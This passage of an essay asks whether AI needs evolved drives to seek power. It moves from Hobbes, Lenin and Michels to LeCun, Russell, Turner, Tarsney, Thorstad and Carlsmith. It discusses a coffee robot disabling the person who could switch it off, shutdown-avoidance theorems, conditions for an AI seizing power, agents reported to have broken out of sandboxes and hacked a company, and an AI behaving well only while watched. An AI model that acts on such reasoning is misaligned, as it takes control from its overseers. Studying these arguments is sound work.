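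Natural selection could well have produced a desire to be free of others' control. Someone who lets others control him may lose food, allies and choice of partner over many years, and these losses would be hard to trace to any one time he gave in. Robson's argument about desires for useful things would then apply, and a dislike of being controlled would protect a person who could not foresee the losses. Hunter-gatherers' readiness to unite against a bully fits this idea. But many of the harms of being controlled are immediate and obvious, so children could also learn to dislike it without an innate tendency to do so. None of the experiments on power was designed to distinguish an innate dislike from a learned one.

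So the nine studies don't show that human power-seeking comes from reasoning. If autonomy is an evolved drive, people may reason only about how to satisfy it, as a hungry person reasons about where to buy lunch. They may not even reason that far. A child who notices that adults give orders and go to bed when they like can associate authority with freedom without ever examining the connection. The research by Leach and colleagues suggests that many adults haven't examined it closely either.

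People who already have about as much freedom as they could use would be a better test. A rich retired executive who answers to nobody gains no autonomy by joining another board, so if Lammers and his co-authors are right, she should have little desire to join. If she joins anyway, it may be because she enjoys the influence or the esteem, or because she believes the organisation does some good in the world.

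## Do people with a cause seek power without wanting it for itself?

An executive who joins a board because she believes in its work wants power for the sake of a cause. Many revolutionaries and reformers have described themselves the same way, and some of them went on to rule whole countries. If they described themselves accurately, they show that people can pursue power to an extreme without enjoying it, and they are the nearest human equivalent to an AI that wants power only because it helps with some other goal.

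### Power to protect what one has

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes explained how people could want ever more power without being greedy for it. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), he attributed to everyone "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He thought some people hope for greater pleasure than they already have, while others would be content with moderate power but can't be sure of keeping it unless they acquire more.

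Hobbes set out the reasoning two chapters later, in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*. Where no government keeps order, even the strongest man is in danger, because a weak one can kill him by stealth or with the help of others. Someone who plants crops on good land can expect his neighbours to take it, and they then face the same danger. The most reasonable protection is to strike first and keep mastering people until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat.

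Hobbes added that some people enjoy contemplating their own power and conquer more than their safety requires. These people want power for its own sake. Their neighbours would be happy to live within modest limits, but the neighbours have to expand too because they couldn't survive for long by defence alone. So a few people who love power can make everyone else seek it as a means of survival.

Hobbes named three main causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, "diffidence" (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation. Only glory is a desire for standing, and it can lead people to fight over a word or a smile. A government that protects everyone removes the need to seek power for safety. It may frighten a proud man into keeping the peace, but he will still want others to value him as highly as he values himself.

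Hobbes thought kings first secure their power with laws at home and wars abroad, and then develop new desires. Some want fame from further conquests, some ease and sensual pleasure, and some admiration for their skill in an art. By the removal test, a king who settles down to a life of pleasure wanted power as a means, while one who goes on conquering for fame wants status.

The same argument can apply to a cause as to the farmer's land. A party that abolishes serfdom has to stay in office, or its opponents may bring serfdom back. It can protect the reform further by taking away their newspapers and army commands. Its members could do this without wanting anything for themselves. Hobbes, however, thought that men with a high opinion of their own wisdom about government tend to be ambitious, because without public office "the honour of their wisdom is lost".

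### Love of power as a basic motive

Bertrand Russell gave the love of power a much larger role. In *Power, a new social analysis* (1938), he set out to prove that power is as fundamental to social science as energy is to physics. Like energy, it has many forms, including wealth, weapons, official authority and influence over opinion. People can convert each form into the others, so he thought it a mistake to treat wealth or any other form as the source of the rest. He also held that moderately comfortable people pursue power rather than wealth, and may give up wealth to get it.

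People who still seek power when they are comfortable may want it for its own sake. Hobbes could reply that they have more to lose and seek power to protect it. Russell's "love of power" is also hard to use as evidence that people want power for its own sake, because he defined it as the desire to produce intended effects on the world. By that definition, any desire that a person can't satisfy at once leads to some love of power. Russell pointed out that someone who loves his neighbour will want the power to make that neighbour happy.

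He illustrated his distinction between wanting power as a means and as an end with two politicians. One wants certain measures passed, while the other wants personal success and adopts whichever programme seems most likely to bring it. One possible test is what a politician does when his programme and his career conflict, though even a sincere reformer may drop part of a programme to save the rest.

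Russell thought that nearly everyone loves some limited form of power but few people want power without limit. A woman who enjoys running her household might shrink from being prime minister, and Abraham Lincoln could govern the United States but couldn't face conflict in his own household. Russell thought people like power over matters they feel competent to handle and prefer to follow someone else in other matters. This seems more plausible than his larger claim about social science. Orwell and Stone's *Review of Russell's Power* includes an introduction by Peter Stone, who comments that few would say Russell proved that larger claim.

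### What the Bolsheviks did with power

The Bolsheviks, who ruled Russia from 1917, are a useful case because their leader, Vladimir Lenin, had described power as a means and said when people could do without it. He wrote *The State and Revolution* in August and September 1917, while hiding from the Provisional Government. He argued that workers had to take control of the state to defeat the classes that had exploited them, and that the state would wither away once classes had disappeared, because nobody would need it. Until then, voters could dismiss any official at any time, and officials would earn no more than a worker.

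In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), Lenin argued that workers left to themselves would only form trade unions and bargain with employers, so a disciplined party of full-time revolutionaries had to lead them. In the autumn of 1917 he pressed the party's Central Committee to seize power at once, and offered his resignation when it ignored him. The Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government in November. They won only about a quarter of the vote in the Constituent Assembly elections that followed, well behind the Socialist Revolutionaries. They let the Assembly meet for one day in January 1918 and then closed it. Lenin defended the closure by saying that the soviets, councils of workers and soldiers, were a higher form of democracy.

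Two months later the Bolsheviks made peace with Germany by giving up huge territories in the west, including Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic lands. Many of them wanted to fight on and spread the revolution, but Lenin argued that it would be lost if the government fell, and he got his way after again threatening to resign. His acceptance of the terms suggests that he didn't simply want to rule as many people as possible, but he could have accepted them either to save the revolution or to stay in office.

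During the civil war, the Bolsheviks built up a political police, censored the press and drove rival parties out of public life. They had beaten the main opposing armies by the end of 1920, which removed one of their strongest reasons for emergency rule. In March 1921 sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, once among their keenest supporters, demanded freely elected soviets, and the army crushed them. That month a party congress banned organised factions within the party and began to let peasants sell their surplus grain, a change Lenin called a retreat.

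The Bolsheviks therefore gave up part of their programme more readily than they gave up power. Russell's careerist would do that, but so would a believer who expected to resume the programme later and thought no other party would carry it out. The removal test can't distinguish between the two here, because the dangers never wholly disappeared. Peasants were in revolt, the economy had collapsed and foreign governments were hostile. Lenin's government also decided when the danger was over, so it could always find a reason to keep its powers.

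Russell met Lenin on a visit to Russia in 1920 and described the trip in *The Practice and Theory of Bolshevism*, which criticised the Bolsheviks' fanaticism. Lenin struck him as dictatorial but remarkably free of self-importance, with an almost religious faith in Marxism. One conversation can't establish a man's motives, but Russell disliked the regime and had no reason to flatter its leader. If he was right, Lenin pursued power ruthlessly with little desire for admiration, though he may still have enjoyed control.

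Lenin's motives mattered less once other people could use the powers he had gathered. In notes he dictated in the winter of 1922–23, while seriously ill, he warned that Joseph Stalin had acquired enormous power as the party's general secretary. He advised the party to replace Stalin, but it kept him in the post.

### Giving power up

After leading the American army to victory in the War of Independence, George Washington resigned his command in December 1783 and went home to his estate. He became president in 1789 and left after two terms, although the Constitution didn't yet limit presidents to two. He twice gave up a position he could probably have kept, which is good evidence that he didn't want power above everything else.

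Leaving office was much safer for Washington than it would have been for Lenin. Washington's successors shared most of his aims and wished him no harm, whereas the Bolsheviks expected their enemies to undo the revolution and kill them if they lost power. If both men had wanted power only as a means, they might have behaved just as they did. Washington may also have given up power for status, since he cared a great deal about his reputation and resigning made him one of the most admired men in the world.

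Sometimes a resignation increases a leader's power. In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Robert Michels argued that most leaders who offer to resign are trying to strengthen their position. In 1864 the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle threatened to leave his association unless it protected him from further criticism, and it expelled the critic. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in Italy resigned after a disagreement with ordinary party members over a general strike, and all but three won their seats back. Michels observed that leaders who do this never admit that they want more power, and say instead that they are deferring to the members. Lenin's threats to resign fit this pattern better than Washington's retirement does, because Washington did leave office.

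### How a means becomes an end

Michels was an active member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). He wanted to know why a few leaders ended up controlling parties that believed in equality, and his explanation relies very little on those leaders loving power.

Organizations with thousands of members couldn't gather them all for every decision, so the members chose delegates, whom they at first controlled closely. Some early English trade unions picked delegates by lot or gave everyone a turn. In the Italian farmworkers' leagues, a leader needed four-fifths of the vote, and every member's signature to negotiate with employers. As the work became more complicated, delegates needed legal knowledge and skill at speaking. They became salaried experts, and members with other jobs could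 no longer check what they did or easily replace them. After some years, a delegate came to regard the post as his property.

Michels therefore thought that leaders gain control mainly because the organisation can't manage without them, and less because their character changes. Even a leader who offers to resign purely to keep the peace ends up with more authority over the members. The organisation also becomes harder to question. Socialists saw it as the only means of reaching socialism, so when democracy and organisation conflicted, they gave up democracy.

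Once the posts carried influence and a secure income, they attracted people who wanted those things. The Social Democrats ran a school in Berlin to train officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were experienced employees of the labour movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to return to manual work. Michels reported that those who returned were often discontented with the party. The Jacobin article accepts that large parties tend to develop this way, and adds that party work offered social mobility and relative affluence. An official who is reluctant to give up his post may therefore want the salary.

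Michels called this tendency a law, but he supported it with examples he had chosen himself, mostly from socialist parties and unions. The Bolsheviks' growth fits his account. Joining the party meant risking prison or exile before 1917, but afterwards it could bring a job and authority. Membership rose from about 24,000 at the start of 1917 to more than 700,000 by early 1921. The party expelled many thousands later in 1921, partly to get rid of careerists. New members can thus change the typical motives within a movement even if the founders' motives stay the same.

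Individuals can change too. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that people often take up an activity to satisfy some need and later come to want the activity itself. The original need explains why they started, but it no longer sustains their interest. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A businessman who has long been financially secure may work himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on his plans.

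Allport supported this with experiments. Rats that had learned a task because they were hungry often still performed it after eating their fill. Another researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid. A month after the experiment began, no irritation was visible under a microscope, but the rats still cleaned their ears very often. Allport also cited studies showing that people returned to an interrupted task despite considerable opposition, and that they tended to like what they did well. Someone who has spent twenty years learning to run a revolutionary party has plenty of unfinished work and a rare skill, so he may come to enjoy running it for its own sake.

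The rats in Allport's examples may have had only a habit, without any lasting desire. His businessman might want admiration, or might fear being poor again. Allport made a strong case that behaviour can outlast its original reason, but his examples don't show how often the result is a terminal motive.

### Counting power in speeches

Leaders' own accounts of their motives are weak evidence of whether they wanted power for itself. Most people who lead a movement believe in it to some degree and also enjoy some part of leading it. Russell thought love of power influences most people's actions more than they think it should, which gives them a reason to hide it from themselves and others. Historians study people who reached the top, where ambitious people are probably overrepresented, and know much less about equally devoted members who never wanted office.

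The psychologist David Winter tried to measure leaders' motives from their choice of words instead of their descriptions of themselves. Donley and Winter (1970), in *Measuring the motives of public officials at a distance*, scored American presidents' inaugural addresses from 1905 to 1969 for a need for power and a need for achievement. According to Time magazine, Theodore Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy scored highest on power, with 8.3 images of power per thousand words, followed by Harry Truman with 7.3 and Lyndon Johnson with 6.8. Richard Nixon scored highest on achievement. Winter later scored the inaugural addresses of every president since Washington and added a third motive, affiliation, the need to connect with others.

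These scores are related to what presidents did. Slides from UC Davis (2015) link high power scores with entering wars, gaining territory and using the veto, and low scores with peace agreements. *War Motives*, a set of slides from the University of Michigan, applies a similar measure to international crises by subtracting affiliation imagery from power imagery. The result rose from −8.33 to 3.33 in British and German messages during the crisis of July 1914, which ended in war, and fell from 10.67 to −10.50 in American and Soviet messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which did not. Across nine pairs of crises, those that led to war had significantly more power imagery.

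Nine pairs is a small sample, and some of the crises were connected. One pair, for example, is the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 and the missile crisis a year later. A letter in the magazine Inference argues that such pairs are still informative. It cites debates in the American Senate, which had different levels of power imagery in 1850, when a compromise delayed civil war, and in 1860–61, when compromise failed.

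The scores may not measure a lasting personal motive. Speechwriters draft many inaugural addresses, and a government on the brink of war has to discuss force whether or not its leaders enjoy it. A lasting motive also would not normally rise or fall so much within weeks. In the University of Michigan's *Political psychologist analyzes what makes Bill and Bob run*, Winter reported that power had become more important to Bill Clinton over time and less important to his rival Bob Dole. Either their motives or their circumstances could have changed.

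Reports of what leaders say add another distortion. Winter, in *Enhancement of Enemy's Power Motivation as a Dynamic of Escalation*, found that journalists quote selectively, making the side they oppose seem keener on power and the side they favour less keen, as in coverage of the 1960 and 1980 presidential debates. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found the same bias in British and German newspapers and diplomatic papers from 1914. A historian who learns about a leader mainly from his enemies may therefore overestimate how much the leader wanted power.

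Even a perfect count of references to power would not show whether a writer wanted power for itself or as a means to something else. Lenin's writings of 1917 would presumably score very high because they are about seizing the state, and they would score just as high if he had wanted to seize it only to abolish it.

### One goal above all others

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who was then running the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, gave a warning about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible. It applies to anyone who sincerely puts a cause first. He argued that maximising one thing is dangerous, because people who do so will sacrifice everything else to it, and nobody can define or measure "good" well enough to be sure of maximising the right thing. A strict maximiser would break promises or mislead people whenever that seemed to do more good. Karnofsky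 thought effective altruists mostly avoided this because they were sensible and moderate, and he didn't think their ideas told them where to stop.

Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist who had said he was making money to give it away, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Karnofsky wrote afterwards that he would be less reassuring about people's ability to avoid the dangers he had described. His warning was about maximising in general, but it applies to power because someone who wants as much as possible of anything can nearly always use more power to get it.

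An AI with a goal could have the same reason to seek power as a person with a cause. Hobbes's argument about safety applies to any agent that wants something in the future, faces others who might prevent it, and has no authority that reliably protects it. AI researchers defend instrumental convergence with a similar argument. Michels's argument could apply too, since a company that can no longer run without an AI system will find the system as hard to dismiss as an expert official, whatever its goals are.

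Ideologues are still weak evidence that such reasoning alone can drive a real agent to extremes. Every Bolshevik also had a life to protect and comrades to impress, and many had reason to hate the old regime after years in prison or exile. Without those motives, some might have agreed with Lenin's arguments without acting on them.

Human drives also hold ideologues back. Ideologues get tired, fear death, love their families and worry about what their friends will think, and most care about more than one cause. Karnofsky was relying on that kind of moderation. An AI with a single goal might lack both the ambition that leads people to seek power and the other attachments that make them stop.

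## Would an AI that never evolved have reasons to seek power?

Unlike an ideologue, an AI could have a goal without any evolved desires. Some prominent scientists think such an AI would have no interest in power.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argue that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate any more than horns do. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, which has to come from somewhere else. In animals, it came from natural selection, which favoured instincts for survival and reproduction. Our primate ancestors used their intelligence to dominate each other and have more offspring, so people tend to assume that intelligence and the desire to dominate go together. AI didn't go through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador conclude that it has no survival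 instinct and that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued much the same. He wrote in 2018 that intelligent agents need not become conquerors, and gave women as an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect. Few women have led conquests, but that doesn't mean women lack interest in power. In the six-country experiment on paying to decide for strangers, men and women valued the decision equally.

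Both sides agree that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, and Tarsney lists it among the premises of the argument that AI is dangerous. If a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, making it more intelligent won't make it care about people or dislike power. The two sides disagree about what a machine would do to pursue a goal that has nothing to do with power.

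### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

LeCun and Zador support their case with two intelligent animals. They write that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though the males occasionally fight over females. LeCun and Zador infer that the desire to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

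Field studies of Asian elephants broadly support their description, but among African savannah elephants, older females usually dominate younger ones, and families with older matriarchs tend to displace other families. Female orangutans mostly avoid each other, though they sometimes chase one another from fruit trees. Testosterone doesn't reliably predict dominance either. Female spotted hyenas outrank the males that join their clans, although those males generally have more of it.

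The examples still show that an intelligent animal need not spend its life trying to dominate others, but not whether it lacks the desire or only the opportunity. Orangutans eat fruit scattered across large areas of forest, so an orangutan that wanted to rule others would have to find them first and would gain little. Even an orangutan that reasoned perfectly about its own interests would leave the others alone. In the Hawk–Dove game, by contrast, animals that want only food end up in a hierarchy because they keep competing for the same food.

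### A robot that fetches coffee

The article started an online argument among AI researchers in September 2019. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it finishes, but it can press a button that disables that person. The robot has no survival instinct or wish for power, but it can't deliver coffee while it is off. It therefore does best by pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off.

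Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the person has a 1% chance of switching it off. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. LeCun answered that designers would have to be extraordinarily foolish to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and compared it to building a car without brakes. In this example, the designers could subtract 0.05 from the reward for pressing the button. That would lower it to 0.95, so the robot would leave the person alone.

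That penalty works because the designers thought of the button. The robot could also avoid interruption by locking the kitchen door or hiding its switch, and each of these would need its own penalty. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Stuart Russell replied that a machine nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

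LeCun also argued that the robot would lose its reason to protect itself as soon as it had delivered the coffee, and that people could correct its goals when it misbehaved and build specialised machines to stop it. Stuart Russell gave Facebook as a counterexample, because it had set its systems to maximise clicks and later had to change the objective. LeCun, who worked there, saw this as evidence that people notice such mistakes and fix them. But Facebook's software couldn't plan to prevent the change, and LeCun said in the discussion that essentially no AI system was yet autonomous.

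Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, thought the dispute was about whether people could reliably give machines the right values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success, but that Stuart Russell would want better odds when human survival was at stake.

LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in goals do, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But their solitary way of life explains just as well why they don't. An instrumental motive can be as strong as the goal it serves, though it is easier to remove than a terminal one. A mother who needs money for her child's operation may work harder for it than a miser who loves money itself, but she will stop if a hospital offers to operate for free.

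Simple AI systems have already learned to control objects because doing so was useful. OpenAI trained simulated hiders to stay out of sight and simulated seekers to find them. It didn't reward either side for handling the blocks and ramps around them, but both learned to use them, and the hiders locked the ramps away so the seekers couldn't use them. These agents learned by trial and error and may not have planned anything, but they came to control resources without any evolved desire to do so.

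The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, like Bostrom, bases his case for concern on the usefulness of power, so showing that human ambition evolved doesn't refute his argument. Critics have to show either that power wouldn't help an AI achieve its goals or that the AI wouldn't seek power even if it would help.

### Counting the goals that shutdown would satisfy

Stuart Russell chose his robot's goal. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show that the same tendency holds for most goals. The philosopher David Thorstad sets out their reasoning in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. They define the power of a position as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

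Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's position, V\*(s) is the most reward it could collect from there under a given goal, and E is the average over possible goals. R(s) is the reward for being in that position, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent can no longer affect it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value to the agent by γ, which is less than 1. The fraction in front turns the total reward into roughly an average per step.

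In a simplified version of their example, an agent can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't reverse its choice. Shutdown leads to one permanent outcome. The left room offers a choice of two, and the right room a choice of three. Suppose the agent's goal assigns each of the six outcomes a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent is patient enough to ignore how long each takes to reach. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best.

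| Choice | Outcomes available | Chance that it leads to the best outcome | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Left room | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Right room | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The power of each choice is the average value of the best outcome it allows, which is n/(n + 1) when there are n outcomes. Shutdown is best for only one goal in six, so an agent with a randomly chosen goal would usually avoid shutdown, even though the agent doesn't value staying on for its own sake.

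Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any set of values, at least as many ways of assigning them to the outcomes favour the choice with more options as favour the choice with fewer. They conjecture that highly capable agents would therefore tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad objects that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with ten harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it counts sheep in a different way. With fifteen outcomes now available, the agent would choose to count sheep for two thirds of possible goals. If that were right, designers could make AI safe by giving it more ways to count sheep. A sophisticated agent would more plausibly regard all ten states as much the same. But then we can infer little from the number of outcomes unless we know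 which differences the agent cares about.

Stuart Russell's robot avoids this problem because he specified its goal, and none of the ten states involves delivering coffee. Turner and colleagues wanted a conclusion that didn't depend on a particular goal, so they had to treat goals as if they were drawn at random, but developers don't choose goals that way. An agent that prefers shutdown will choose it even if most rearrangements of its values would make it prefer something else. The theorem matters in practice if training could easily have produced one of those other sets of values, and only evidence about training can show whether it could.

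### When more power is clearly better

Tarsney also asks what an agent would do if we knew almost nothing about its goals, but he starts from a more cautious definition of power. He says one option gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent achieve everything the other would, and more. The agent can never do worse with the more powerful option and might do better, so it is more likely to choose it. Resources such as money, energy and computing power can improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, whatever they are. An agent that could gain such an advantage would almost certainly take it, and might accept a small risk to get it.

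Survival fits this definition too. An agent that stays alive can still do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. Staying alive therefore gives it more options without taking any away.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that some definitions of power, such as the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, make power useful by definition, so calling it useful tells us nothing. Tarsney answers that his results are still informative, because they imply that agents will accept costs and risks to gain power. He concedes that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one option rarely allows everything another does.

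Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose an election has three candidates and an agent can acquire one of two kinds of influence. It can veto a candidate, leaving the other two with equal chances, or back a candidate, who then has a 60% chance while the others have 20% each. If the agent dislikes one candidate and is equally happy with the other two, a veto guarantees a good result, whereas backing someone leaves a 20% chance of a bad one. If it likes only one candidate, vetoing a rival gives that candidate a 50% chance and backing the candidate gives 60%, so neither kind of influence is more powerful for every agent.

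An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could fulfill its goals as well as possible, whatever they were, and the same is nearly true of an agent with almost absolute power. If advanced AI systems have a good chance of gaining that much control, most goals would give them a reason to try, unless trying would set back those goals too much or they expect to do very well without it. In a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can control everything and trying is dangerous, we can predict much less about what an AI will do from the usefulness of power.

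An agent can also gain power without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. People who want different things rarely defer this much, so one agent's gain in power usually does reduce another's.

Gallow accepts that intelligent machines might tend to keep their options open, but he doubts that they would disempower people to do so, because that would leave them fewer agents to interact with. This gives a machine a reason to keep people around but a much weaker reason to leave them in charge, since it could trade with people and learn from them while still stopping them from switching it off.

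### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on AI often run together:

- *Goal Realization* holds that certain things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit* holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* holds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

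An agent can want something without doing everything that would help it get it, because it usually has other goals too. Many people want money but wouldn't rob a bank. Warnings about catastrophe depend on the stronger claim that an agent would pursue its goals to a catastrophic degree, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He thinks the leading arguments don't establish it. Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish it either, because an agent that avoids shutdown might do no more than that, and one that gathers resources may stop well short of taking everyone else's.

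One way to close the gap is to argue that people will build AI systems with badly wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that training often goes wrong in small ways. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. But a slightly wrong goal needn't be dangerous, as with an AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. To make catastrophe likely, the AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern.

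Stuart Russell has described a machine that gives everyone tumours because it was told to cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were a superintelligent computer with that goal, and it refused on moral grounds. He argues that systems which understand human morality this well are unlikely to take instructions so literally. But GPT-4o only had to answer a question, and it gave up nothing by refusing. Its answer shows that a machine can recognise the unstated limits of an instruction, but not that it will respect them during a long task with real tools, when the forbidden action would help.

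### What would make seeking power worthwhile

Carlsmith admits that some of his own earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. He argues that an AI with an incentive to seek power might have stronger reasons not to. He therefore sets out the conditions under which an AI would try to gain power in ways its designers didn't intend.

His first conditions concern planning. The AI must be able to compare plans and act on the one it chooses, and it must stick to that plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider a plan that involves seizing power, because it won't follow a plan it never thinks of, however useful that plan would be.

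To have reason to seek power, an AI must also care about what happens in the world, and care far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish some computer code has no time to break into other computers, even if they would help. This supports LeCun's remark that the coffee robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. But a company might ask an AI to help it grow over five years, which would give the AI enough time. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that plan and pursue real-world results, because such systems can do the work of employees. He is less sure that developers have much reason to build systems that care about the very distant future.

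Finally, seeking power has to look better to the AI than its best alternative. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could hack her firm's payment system and steal $10 million. She has to weigh how satisfied she is with her present life, how much she wants the money, how much she objects to lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid getting caught.

Suppose her present life is worth 10 to her, on some scale. Getting away with the money is worth 40, minus 15 for what she would have to do to get it, and failing is worth −30. If she has an even chance of success, the theft is worth

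0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 30 = −2.5,

so she keeps her job. If a flaw in the system raises her chance of success to 90%, the theft is worth 19.5, and she does better by stealing. Her desires haven't changed, only her opportunities.

Carlsmith has suggested that most people don't seem hungry for power because they have few easy opportunities to gain it. Few would devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People who live quietly may think power takes too much effort to get. But many of them would also turn down a great deal of power if they had to hurt someone to get it.

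The example also suggests two ways to keep an AI from seizing power. Developers can shape its motives, for instance by making it averse to deception, or they can limit its options so that an attempt would probably fail. People do both to prevent theft, teaching children not to steal and locking their doors. Carlsmith thinks that writers on AI have paid too much attention to extremes, such as an AI that people could trust with unlimited power, and too little to combining moderately good motives with moderately effective limits.

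Safeguards would no longer help against an AI that could easily take over the world in many different ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure, and if it objected to one method, it could look for another. It would then have reason to take over even if it only slightly preferred control to its best alternative. Carlsmith's argument differs from Tarsney's, but both think that the usefulness of power predicts an AI's behaviour best when the AI can gain overwhelming power without giving up much. Both leave open whether any AI will be in that position.

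### Which version of the objection survives?

LeCun's recent arguments rely less on evolution and more on the limits of today's AI. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). A month later he called AI taking over the world science fiction, according to 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He said that present systems aren't smart enough to control humanity and that progress will be gradual, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear.

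After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had designed their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, very badly (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called such incidents entirely preventable.

If LeCun is right about the agents, they had no desire to dominate the other company and broke into it because that helped them complete their task. This supports Stuart Russell's argument, which doesn't depend on such a desire, but it also fits LeCun's view that better engineering could have prevented the harm. Russell and LeCun therefore disagree mostly about whether engineers can keep containing such systems as they become more capable, and the fact that AI never evolved doesn't settle that.

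Pinker still makes the evolutionary objection. In September 2026 he turned down the blogger Scott Alexander's invitation to debate the danger and answered him in an open letter. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, Pinker thinks that stories about an AI sacrificing humanity to make paperclips confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. But the AI in that story harms people because they are in the way of making paperclips, which requires no desire to dominate them. Pinker's better argument is that the story assumes an AI obsessed with a single goal, since an AI with several goals might give up some paperclips to avoid hurting people.

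Pinker concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and recommends careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. He also argues in his letter that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, because every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that he only needs to assume this progress will continue past the human level. They disagree here about what AI will be able to do, which is a separate question from what it will want.

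An AI that plans can have reason to seek power as a means to its goals, whatever its history, so the claim that an AI won't seek power because it never evolved is too strong. But not having evolved is a good reason not to expect an AI to inherit the human desires for rank, admiration or control. Unless training creates a similar desire, the AI should lose interest in power when it no longer serves its goals, whereas a person may go on wanting it.

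A more promising version of the objection compares natural selection with AI developers. Natural selection often favoured ancestors who gained power over others, and nothing guided it away from that result. Developers can test for unwanted power-seeking and train against it. They may fail, especially if an AI behaves well only while they are watching, but they don't have to start with an animal that already wants to outrank others.

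## Can dominance hierarchies form among learning agents with no drive for rank?

An AI with no wish to outrank anyone could still end up doing so, as animals that want only food do in the Hawk–Dove game. But real animals also inherit instincts for fighting and submitting, so their behaviour can't show that incentives alone are enough to produce a hierarchy. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using artificial agents with no such instincts. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, rewarded them only with points, and looked for a rank order.

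### The game of Chicken

The agents played Chicken, which is Hawk–Dove under another name. The table shows how many points an agent gets in each round.

| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

As before, an agent does best by playing hawk against a dove and dove against a hawk. Suppose it can't predict its opponent, who plays hawk with probability p. Hawk then earns 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p on average, and dove earns −2p. These are equal when p is 5/13, or about 38%. If both agents play hawk that often, neither can gain by changing, and each averages about −0.77 points a round. Both would do better if they always played dove and scored 0, but then either could gain 5 points by switching to hawk.

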